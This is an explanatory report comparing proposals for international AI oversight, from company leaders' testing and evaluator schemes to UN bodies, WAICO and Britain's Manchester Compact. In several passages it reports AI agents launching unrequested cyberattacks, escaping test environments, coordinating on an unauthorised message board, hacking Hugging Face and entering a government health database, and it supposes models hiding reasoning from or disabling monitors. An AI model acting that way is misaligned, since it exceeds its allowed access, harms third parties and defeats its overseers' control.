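Internationally, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their rules on AI risks. He hoped that the benefits would draw in other countries and eventually the whole world. But each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition would have no inspectors who could overrule a government. He warned that AI might soon become more like nuclear material than aircraft, and that stronger regulation might then be necessary.

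### Evaluators inside the companies

By September, Amodei thought that testing models was not enough and that companies had to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and cited an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents had launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable group that was just as badly behaved could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

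Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, ongoing access similar to that of employees. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both how it trained its models and the finished products. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement immediately, and he asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

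Embedded evaluators would be better at verifying a slowdown than Hassabis's 30-day review, because they could notice a lab secretly training a stronger model, which the review would probably miss. However, evaluators whom a company invites in voluntarily lack the legal authority of a bank supervisor, so the company can ask them to leave. An American evaluator also wouldn't reassure a rival government any more than CAISI would.

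Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

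On 23 September he made three requests to the UN Security Council, speaking just after Altman. Slashdot quotes his call for "narrow agreements" that every member could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons or letting others use a country's AI to make them. Almost every government already rejects biological weapons, so a promise not to make them with AI should be easy to accept. A promise to stop others would be harder, because a government would have to make sure that its companies' models did not help them, which would be especially difficult with a model that anyone can download and alter.

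Amodei also asked for evaluation and verification systems that keep pace with AI, so that states can see what frontier models can do and check each other's commitments. Verification between states goes further than a company's promise to admit evaluators. He did not name an agency to run these systems or describe what access a foreign inspector would have.

Finally, he asked for common global standards for testing models for loss of control and misuse, and a system for notifying other countries of AI incidents that matter to global security. The system could work much like the way governments share news of a disease outbreak. It would need rules about timing, because reporting a newly discovered software weakness before anyone had fixed it would help attackers.

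### How far the company leaders agree

Hassabis and Amodei divide the work differently:

| Task | Hassabis | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which models to cover | Benchmark scores | Training compute and company size |
| Testing for safety and misuse | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Independent evaluators or a government agency |
| Stopping a release | Failure would bar a model from the US market, once the tests became compulsory | A government agency, possibly through a court |
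| Protecting weights | Good practice, which the body would encourage | A legal duty |
| Checking a slowdown | No method given | Evaluators inside each company |
| Verification between states | No method given | Systems for states to build, with no agency named |

In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* argued that the two men and Altman had come to roughly agree that outsiders should examine frontier models before release, that the United States should set the terms, and that the rules should cover only the most powerful models. It acknowledged that they disagreed about whether the government should have the final say, and summed up their preferences as an FAA, a FINRA and an IAEA for AI.

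The leaders agree on testing, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called Hassabis's framework "excellent". But Axios overstated their agreement on the ability to limit access to dangerous models. Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block releases, Hassabis wanted that power to develop later, and OpenAI had proposed a federal evaluator without it.

Other executives objected to an industry standards body. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against one, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails, but asked who would write them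 and whose interests they would protect.

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three labs planned to launch a joint body without government oversight by early 2027. Both Hassabis and Amodei had wanted more government involvement. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the labs had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

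The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set rules for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the labs were still debating in September whether it should test models itself. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers at the start. The labs had FINRA in mind as a model, but FINRA is backed by the SEC, and a brokerage that FINRA expels generally cannot go on dealing with the public, whereas an AI company that left a voluntary association could keep selling its models.

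### Why a Chinese developer would submit

Hassabis said his rules would apply to frontier models from any country. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that foreign developers, notably Chinese ones, have no clear reason to seek American approval. The only incentive Hassabis offered was access to the US market.

That could be enough for a company with many American customers. If a French or Canadian developer earned a third of its revenue in the United States, a month of testing would be a small burden compared with losing that revenue. A Chinese developer that sold mostly at home would have much less to lose, and might reasonably expect the US government to shut it out on other grounds even if its model passed.

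In aviation, for example, manufacturers around the world seek FAA approval because they want to sell to American airlines. But China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with Chinese approval alone, because Chinese airlines were ready to buy it.

An AI model is harder to keep out of the United States than an airliner. If a developer puts a model's weights online, Americans can download them whether or not the model has passed a test. The government could forbid American cloud companies to host the model, which would keep it out of many businesses, but it could not easily remove copies from private computers. Hassabis told Axios that dangerous capabilities could appear within 18 months in open-source models beyond any government's control.

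A company might also decide that market access is not a good enough reason to submit a model. A Chinese company would be showing an unreleased model to a body that works with US national security agencies, and the Chinese government might well forbid it. Similarly, Google would probably hesitate to send an unreleased model to a Chinese state laboratory in return for access to Chinese customers.

The market-access rule could protect many American users from untested models and bring in companies from friendly countries, but it would probably not persuade China to let outsiders check its most advanced work. Amodei's coalition offers a stronger incentive, since chips are harder to replace than American customers. However, its members would have to reject AI-powered repression, a condition Beijing is unlikely to accept. China has asked instead for a global AI organisation open to every country.

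## The UN Secretary-General's proposals and what the UN has built

The United Nations has 193 member states, so it is an obvious home for an AI organisation open to every country. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea of an AI agency in June 2023. But only governments can create one, and so far they have set up a scientific panel and an annual conference, neither of which has the power to carry out inspections.

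### What Guterres proposed in 2023

At Guterres's press briefing on false information online, in New York on 12 June 2023, a reporter asked whether the UN should bring world leaders together to discuss AI. He said he "would be favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He also mentioned that OpenAI's chief executive, who had proposed something similar a few weeks earlier, had recently attended a meeting of the UN's senior managers.

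When the reporter asked how the agency would work, Guterres replied that "only Member States can create it", not the UN's own staff. He liked the IAEA because it has deep technical knowledge and some limited regulatory functions, but he did not mention inspections.

A Secretary-General can appoint advisers, publish proposals and call meetings, but only governments can grant a right to enter a data centre, usually through a treaty like the IAEA's Statute. So Guterres could promise only an advisory body that day.

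He also doubted that detailed rules would last, because norms that governments set today "will probably be outdated tomorrow". He wanted binding law for a few red lines, such as a ban on weapons that kill without human control, and, for much of the rest, codes of conduct that people could keep revising. Flexible codes suit safety standards better than verification, because inspectors need a fixed limit to check against.

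In July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, Guterres welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN body and named three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). The IPCC reviews research. ICAO sets aviation standards and audits how well national authorities apply them. Only the IAEA sends inspectors to look for cheating. A body inspired by all three might therefore work only on safety, or it might also verify compliance.

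Guterres wanted the new body to run "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". Monitoring could mean checking whether states keep their commitments, but elsewhere in the speech he talked about monitoring future risks, which is closer to safety work.

The Secretary-General said AI would be hard to govern because the public already had powerful models, private companies led the field, and people could move AI tools around the world with very little trace. The lack of a trace is a particular problem for an agency modelled on the IAEA. Inspectors can discover that uranium is missing by weighing what remains, but a similar check would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original file stays in place.

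### Why the Advisory Body did not recommend an agency

Guterres set up his High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and served as individuals rather than as government representatives.

The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, published in December 2023, proposed seven functions that needed to be carried out internationally and left the choice of institution for later. The United Nations press release *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) lists the main ones, from regular assessments of where AI is heading to binding norms of accountability. Many governments would resist binding norms, though few would object to assessments.

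Of these functions, harmonising standards and risk-management frameworks is safety work. Monitoring risks and coordinating emergency responses could serve safety if a model fails, or security if somebody misuses it. Binding norms come closest to verification, because someone would have to check whether states and companies obeyed them. Much of the rest was about development, such as helping poorer countries get data, computing power and skilled people.

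The Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Guterres had asked its members to consider the possible functions, form and timing of a new agency. They answered that they did "not currently recommend establishing such an agency".

One reason was that the members had concentrated on near-term risks and opportunities and knew how difficult it is to build a large international institution. They preferred a network of smaller bodies, connected by a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat. One of the office's first tasks would be to help countries compare their risk thresholds and safety frameworks.

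The members also thought AI was too different from nuclear energy. Nuclear work involves specific materials and well-defined processes, and states control much of the equipment. AI is a vague term for a technology with many uses, and much of it is privately controlled. The members also expected AI weapons to be cheap to build and easy to hide, unlike nuclear weapons.

This argument is convincing for AI in general, but less so for training frontier models. Training them is expensive and uses so much electricity that it is fairly hard to hide, so an agency that checked only the largest training runs would have a task more like the IAEA's. The comparison no longer holds after training, because a government can then copy the finished model onto other machines.

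Aviation was an imperfect match too, because governments can separate civilian from military aircraft far more easily than civilian from military uses of a general-purpose model. Still, the Advisory Body was interested in how ICAO's standards take effect. Airlines and manufacturers follow them because countries can deny market access to those that don't. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering without a treaty, relies on peer reviews and the damage a bad review does to a country's reputation. An AI body could use either method without inspectors of its own.

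The members did leave room for an agency later. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, governments might need an institution with powers of "monitoring, reporting, verification, and enforcement". They suggested six functions for it:

- setting standards and norms for AI safety
- monitoring AI systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights
- receiving and investigating reports of incidents and misuse
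- verifying compliance with international obligations
- coordinating accountability, emergency responses and remedies after safety incidents
- promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses of AI

This agency would handle safety, verification and the part of security that deals with misuse. Nothing on the list clearly covers protecting a model's weights from theft.

The members thought governments might reconsider if developers seemed likely to build uncontrollable or uncontainable systems, if nobody could trace a system back to the people or states behind it, or if AI showed signs of superintelligence. They did not say who would decide whether any of these had happened. By late 2026 there was a reasonable case that uncontainable systems had become a real prospect, since OpenAI had paused its most advanced work after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

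The final report cited chemical weapons as a precedent for building up powers gradually, since governments moved from the first Hague Convention in 1899 to a full ban in 1993. It also warned that AI moves so quickly that governments could respond too late if they waited for a threat to emerge. As an interim solution, it proposed having experts keep watch.

### The Panel and the Dialogue

Governments took up the idea of expert assessment in September 2024, when they agreed to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly set out the details in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

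The General Assembly appoints the Panel's 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. This stops one country or company from dominating the Panel, but it also means at most four members can be American or Chinese, although companies in those two countries build most frontier models.

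Each year the Panel publishes a report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Under the resolution, the report should be a policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive" synthesis of "existing research". Suppose a company finds in an internal test that its new model can hide its reasoning from monitors, and does not publish the result. The Panel has no right to demand the result or test the model. If the company does publish it, the Panel can describe the danger but should not tell governments what to do about it.

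The Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of seven subjects the resolution lists, alongside human rights, open-source software and the needs of developing countries. Two co-chairs write a summary at the end.

The Dialogue requires less of governments than even the peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, because a government can attend the Dialogue without reporting anything.

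Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. This restriction matters little for discussion, but it would leave a large gap in a verification agency's coverage, because a government could move a forbidden training run into a military data centre. The resolution gives the two bodies no budget of their own. Guterres had to find staff from existing resources, and the General Assembly encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions.

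Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a site, test a model or order anyone to do anything. They help with safety by spreading knowledge, do almost nothing for security, and offer a place where governments could discuss verification.

A month after the resolution, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told the Security Council that countries may not trust each other, so any agreement between them has to be verifiable. He said this needs new technology, "just like we did for nuclear", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). Bengio added that researchers were already working on software and hardware for this. At the same meeting, the United States rejected any "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Klare (2025) reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

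Governments will have a chance to go further in 2027, when the co-chairs of that year's Dialogue in New York must consult them on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The results will inform a review during the General Assembly session that begins that September, when governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

### The first Dialogue, in Geneva

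The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers, and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum in which all 193 member states took part. The two counts differ, and 163 is probably closer to the number that attended. The group was still far wider than the one at the June lunch where G7 leaders and company executives discussed a standards forum.

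Guterres opened the meeting by warning that someone was running an experiment on society "without a plan, and without consent", as quoted in United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. The Panel released a preliminary report at the meeting. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, write that the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to children and women, and the erosion of democratic institutions. It called urgently for guardrails.

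Guterres also announced a pledge on child safety, a network for training people in AI, an initiative on AI's environmental effects and a Global Fund for AI. Only the child safety pledge is mainly about safety, and as a pledge, it depends on the goodwill of its signatories.

The fund could help a future agency persuade countries to accept inspections. If it paid for computing power, the UN could offer that in return, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. But most of the countries that need the money are not training frontier models, so the offer would have little influence on the countries where verification matters most.

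CADE's account of the co-chairs' summary lists digital divides, infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation as recurring themes. Safe AI was among the four planned themes, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Many governments feared missing out on AI at least as much as losing control of it, which set their concerns apart from those of OpenAI or Anthropic. An agency that only inspected frontier developers would do little for these governments, which may be why the Advisory Body kept development on its list.

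### What Guterres asked for in autumn 2026

By September, AI companies were discussing voluntary pauses. At a press conference on 16 September, Guterres said that pauses which are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said that governments had the first responsibility to protect their citizens from AI threats but also needed to coordinate.

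OpenAI's pause that month illustrates the unevenness, since the company later said that it had lost ground to competitors by stopping. A pause is also hard to verify without chip records or staff inside the company, because a data centre that stops training can keep using electricity to serve customers.

Six days later, in his last annual address to the General Assembly, Guterres asked the countries that lead in AI to share information about new safety risks, cooperate on testing and create the conditions for "responsible pacing" (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). Altman and Amodei spoke to the Security Council the next day.

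Guterres returned to the Council on 24 November and asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", and a multilateral framework to manage them with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted companies to be accountable, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear equipment are. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported the same day that he wanted countries to develop the framework within a year.

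| What Guterres asked for | Function | Power that the UN lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses that others can check | Verification | Access to chip records or company staff |
| Shared information on safety risks | Safety | A way to make states and companies report |
| Cooperation on testing | Safety, and security where the tests cover misuse | Access to unreleased models |
| Common baselines for frontier systems | Safety | A way to make the baselines binding |
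| Common methods to evaluate and verify risks | Safety, and security where the risk is misuse | A right to carry out the evaluations |
| Independent oversight | Probably verification | Inspectors, and a right of entry |
| Accountable companies | Any of the three | Authority over private companies |

The phrase "verify risks" can mislead because verifying a risk is different from verifying a commitment. A tester can confirm a risk, such as a model's ability to help somebody make a biological weapon, with the company's cooperation. Verifying a commitment means confirming that a government has not trained a forbidden model elsewhere, which cannot depend on cooperation. A common test method would help with both, but it would not find a model trained in secret.

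Independent oversight is the request closest to the agency Guterres welcomed in 2023. In the reported parts of his November speech, he did not say who would provide that oversight or cite the IAEA as a model for it. As reported, none of his autumn requests specifically concerned protecting model weights from theft.

A year is very little time for a treaty. The IAEA's Statute came into force in July 1957, about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. Governments could agree on a voluntary framework faster, particularly if they used the review planned for 2027, but it would have the weakness that Guterres had criticised in voluntary pauses.

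### Who will succeed Guterres

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. One of the candidates to replace him, the Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat Ivonne A-Baki, has made the nuclear comparison more bluntly than he did. She told the news agency AFP in a 16 September interview that countries should regulate AI the same way as nuclear weapons, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a Lithuanian report. She warned that a third world war would involve both.

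Taken literally, this would be an odd model, since the main nuclear treaty makes an exception for five nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China. A-Baki seems to have wanted the opposite for AI, because she said those two countries had to reach an agreement to protect humanity. She thought a Secretary-General could step in when the Security Council was paralysed. The report does not mention an agency, inspectors or any particular limit on AI.

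A-Baki, whom Tonga nominated, was one of eight candidates in August, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026). The Security Council must recommend one of them to the General Assembly, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate.

By 4 December the Council still had not agreed on the next Secretary-General. It had held its tenth informal secret vote four days earlier, and ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the results for four candidates. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led with 11 votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, including one from a permanent member. Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana had the same totals, but two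 of the votes against her came from permanent members.

Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, knows better than any other candidate what an inspection agency can and cannot do. But he looked unlikely to win, with seven votes in favour and eight against, three of them from permanent members.

Some diplomats speculate that a UN under-secretary-general could act as caretaker if the Council does not decide in time, according to the Associated Press report on ABC News. The new Secretary-General will have no more power than Guterres to create an AI agency, and will have been in office for less than eleven months when Guterres's one-year deadline for the framework arrives.

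## Government plans from the United States, China and Britain

The framework Guterres wants depends above all on the United States and China. Both set out their positions at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, as did Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. All three were prepared to share some safety work, but none offered to let foreigners check what its companies were doing.

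### The Security Council meeting

France called the meeting as that month's president of the Council, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Britain had held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States had held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

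Recent incidents had made these risks harder to dismiss. That week the UN's Scientific Panel described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

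Four outsiders, including Altman and Amodei, briefed the Council. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, spoke at the same meeting as the head of the company whose agents had hacked Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, by then co-chair of the Scientific Panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua.

A definition would matter in a case like Australia's. If an agent gets into a foreign database but copies nothing, its developer might consider that a minor fault and not report it, while the government that owns the database might consider it a hack. With an agreed definition, the developer would at least know that it had to report the incident.

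France, the host government, went furthest. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports Barrot as saying that the international community must now regulate AI, "just as with the atom back then." France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security. Because this argument concerns misuse, it supports an international role in security more directly than one in preventing accidents.

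According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Barrot also urged governments to write rules together within the UN and to strengthen "保障监督", the standard Chinese term for the IAEA's safeguards. The term may be only a translator's choice, because the reported parts of the speech do not mention inspectors.

Liberia agreed that AI was a matter for the Council. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, did not want governments to wait for a total collapse before building collective defences, but he warned against both too much and too little regulation, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

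Russia wanted each state to decide at national level how people keep control of AI. It said international dialogue should take place between governments and rest on consensus, which would let any single government block an inspection system. Russia can also veto UN Security Council resolutions.

Two days before the meeting, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a US-based campaign group, responded by listing steps that any country could take alone, such as licensing AI developers and barring unsafe companies from its market. A country could use those powers even if it could not get Washington or Beijing to accept an agency, but only over companies that want to do business there.

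### The United States: allies and a notification deal

Speaking for the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". The Center on International Cooperation also quotes him as warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had taken the same position the day before.

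Kratsios objected to giving an international body authority over AI, but not to all cooperation. He told other governments that the United States wanted "our allies and partners" to share in the benefits. That fits an arrangement in which Washington chooses the members and keeps the final say over American companies.

Such an arrangement had come up over lunch at the G7 in June, when participants discussed a standards forum that the United States might lead. Semafor reported the discussion but no decision, and OpenAI was still calling for a US-led coalition in September, which suggests that governments had not yet created one.

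A G7 forum could do useful safety work. If American and British testers used the same method to check whether a model hides its reasoning, each could rely on the other's results instead of repeating the tests. The forum might also help with security, because allies already share intelligence about hackers. But it would leave out China, so it could do little for verification.

The United States has gone further with China on AI incidents. Before President Xi's state visit to Washington that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, Borenstein and Peltz reported. By 8 October the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow US–China deal on such incidents. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) therefore slightly oversimplifies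 in dividing the two powers between global guardrails and market forces.

A notification agreement could serve safety when an AI agent escapes, and security when somebody steals or misuses a model. It resembles a nuclear treaty that governments adopted in 1986, after Chernobyl, requiring them to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Sweden had detected the fallout before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, so a government that hides a large release of radiation risks being found out.

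Some AI incidents leave no evidence abroad. If a Chinese agent broke into an American hospital's computers, the hospital's records might show it. If the agent instead disabled its monitors inside a laboratory in Hangzhou, the American government would probably learn of it only from the Chinese government or from spies. Even an incident that crosses a border can stay hidden for a long time. According to a headline in The News International, Australia learned of the OpenAI agent's intrusion months afterwards, although Australia and the United States are close allies.

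### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Of the three plans, only China's rests on a signed treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the other founders, and Caixin Global (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon.

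According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July. That brought the total to at least 34 signatories. The United States has not joined, so WAICO has no authority over the American companies that build many of the strongest models.

The organisation promises to follow the purposes of the UN Charter but is independent of the UN. Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, and said AI could not be governed by a handful of countries or companies, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave China some of the UN's prestige, although the UN has no control over the new body.

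WAICO's stated aim is to steer AI development in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source AI, according to a summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states. It also aims to widen access to AI and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy systems.

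Harmonising standards can be a form of safety work, as it would be in a G7 forum. If Indonesia and Kazakhstan adopted the same test for whether a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses, an Indonesian hospital could use results from Kazakhstan, as long as it trusted the laboratory there.

Support for open-source AI has mixed effects. Outsiders can test an open model without asking its developer for access, which helps safety. But guarding weights that anyone can download does little good, and anyone who wants to misuse the model can remove its protections. Open weights also reveal little about how much compute the developer used, and nothing about its private models.

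None of these functions amounts to verification, but WAICO's structure would allow its members to add verification later. Its Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The Council can also set up working groups and other bodies, and admit observers. A working group could draft rules for counting chips, but inspectors would also need each host government's consent.

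China's other statements make an early move in that direction unlikely. Fu Cong, its ambassador to the UN, told the Council in September that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology. He criticised exclusive "small circles" for forcing countries to take sides and splitting technical standards, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He did want better rules, emergency responses and cooperation across borders, and action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. China also called for technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight, but a national regulator could provide that.

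In November Fu defended every country's right to use technology for "peaceful purposes" and opposed using a technological advantage to violate another state's sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). The phrase is familiar from nuclear diplomacy, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy but requires most members to accept inspections. In Xinhua's account, Fu did not mention inspections.

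WAICO appears to have been founded, but it may not be operating yet. States usually have to ratify a treaty after signing it, and it takes effect only once enough of them have ratified it. The IAEA's Statute, for example, took effect about nine months after it was signed. Fu told the Council in September that WAICO had come into being and invited more countries to join. But the Chinese accounts from July to September report only signatures, and do not mention a first meeting of WAICO's own Council, a head of its Secretariat or any finished standard.

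China may benefit from WAICO even if the organization carries out no inspections. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer, sees WAICO as part of a race between the United States and China, in which either country would gain considerably from writing the world's rules for AI. Countries that adopt standards written in Shanghai may find Chinese models easier to buy. A forum led from Washington could make American models easier to buy in the same way, so commercial motives are not evidence of which plan would make AI safer.

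### Britain's Manchester Compact

Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency and seek a single set of global standards for safe development. He agreed with AI companies that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He also wanted companies to be open about their work and governments to become better at preventing accidents.

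On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". According to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will seek a compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction.

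So far, Britain has announced an aim and a list of subjects. Other governments have not agreed to a text, and Britain has not said who would check compliance. The last column below, which is not part of the British proposal, therefore sets out what a checker would need.

| Element of the Compact | Function | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Safety | Tests of whether people can stop a system, and a view of how the company runs it |
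| Disclosure of risks and incidents | Safety, and security where the incident is a theft or misuse | A way to find incidents that nobody reported |
| Independent checks | Safety or security, and verification only if rival governments trust the checker | Access to models, records and staff |
| Beneficial use | None of the three | Probably no more than national reports |

Governments may disagree about whether a test is "independent". If Britain's AI Security Institute tested an American company's new model and confirmed what the company had said about its risks, the British public might be satisfied, because the institute is independent of the company. Chinese officials would probably want a Chinese expert on the team, or evidence they could examine themselves, and the company and the US government might refuse both.

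Disclosure has a different weakness, because it can make an honest company look worse than a secretive one. If one developer reports twelve incidents in a year and its rival reports none, the rival may have safer models or may not have reported its incidents. Evaluators inside both companies, as Amodei has proposed, could help determine which is true.

The G20 is a promising place to agree on principles but is poorly suited to enforcing them. Its members include the United States, China and Russia, and at least four members (China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia) have signed the WAICO agreement. In 2019 its leaders backed non-binding AI principles. But the G20 decides by consensus and has no permanent secretariat that could employ inspectors. The United States, which told the Security Council that it wanted no new global structure, would also have to accept the text. A voluntary compact without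 an agency might avoid that objection, which would give Britain a reason to keep the independent checks vague.

Britain may also ask other countries for commitments before it makes them compulsory at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI law. This order makes some sense, because a national law that conflicts with a later agreement would need rewriting. But a British law that gave independent evaluators a right of access would show other governments what kind of check Britain has in mind.

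### Whether foreign inspectors could enter

The American, Chinese and British plans overlap most on safety standards. The United States might write them with allies, China wants to harmonise them through WAICO while keeping the UN as the main channel, and Britain wants a single set through the G20. If all three efforts succeed, a developer could face three sets of standards, and governments would have to agree on how passing one compares with passing another.

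The United States, China and Britain have also all shown interest in sharing information about incidents or responding to them together, which a government can do without letting outsiders into its facilities. They have offered one another very little cooperation on preventing the theft of models, since each treats its strongest models partly as a national asset.

As announced or reported, none of the plans would give a foreign inspector the right to enter a company or a data centre. Britain's independent checks would come closest, but only if Britain persuades other countries to open their companies to foreign checkers.

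All three governments have accepted foreign inspectors in other fields. Each has an agreement that lets the IAEA apply safeguards at civilian nuclear sites the government has chosen to offer, and all three belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. They could therefore accept AI inspections without abandoning a principle they have held until now. They would first need a limit on AI that each wanted the others to observe, and the United States argued against having one at the Security Council.

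## Academic designs built on safety standards and certification

Governments that are reluctant to admit foreign inspectors are much more willing to discuss shared safety standards. Several academic designs for an AI agency begin with such standards. They differ on who would check that countries apply the standards and what a country would lose by ignoring them.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and groups such bodies into seven types. One type coordinates policy by helping countries adopt matching rules, and sometimes certifies that they have done so. Another enforces restrictions through licences, export controls or inspections. The other five do work such as scientific assessment, joint research and sharing the benefits of AI.

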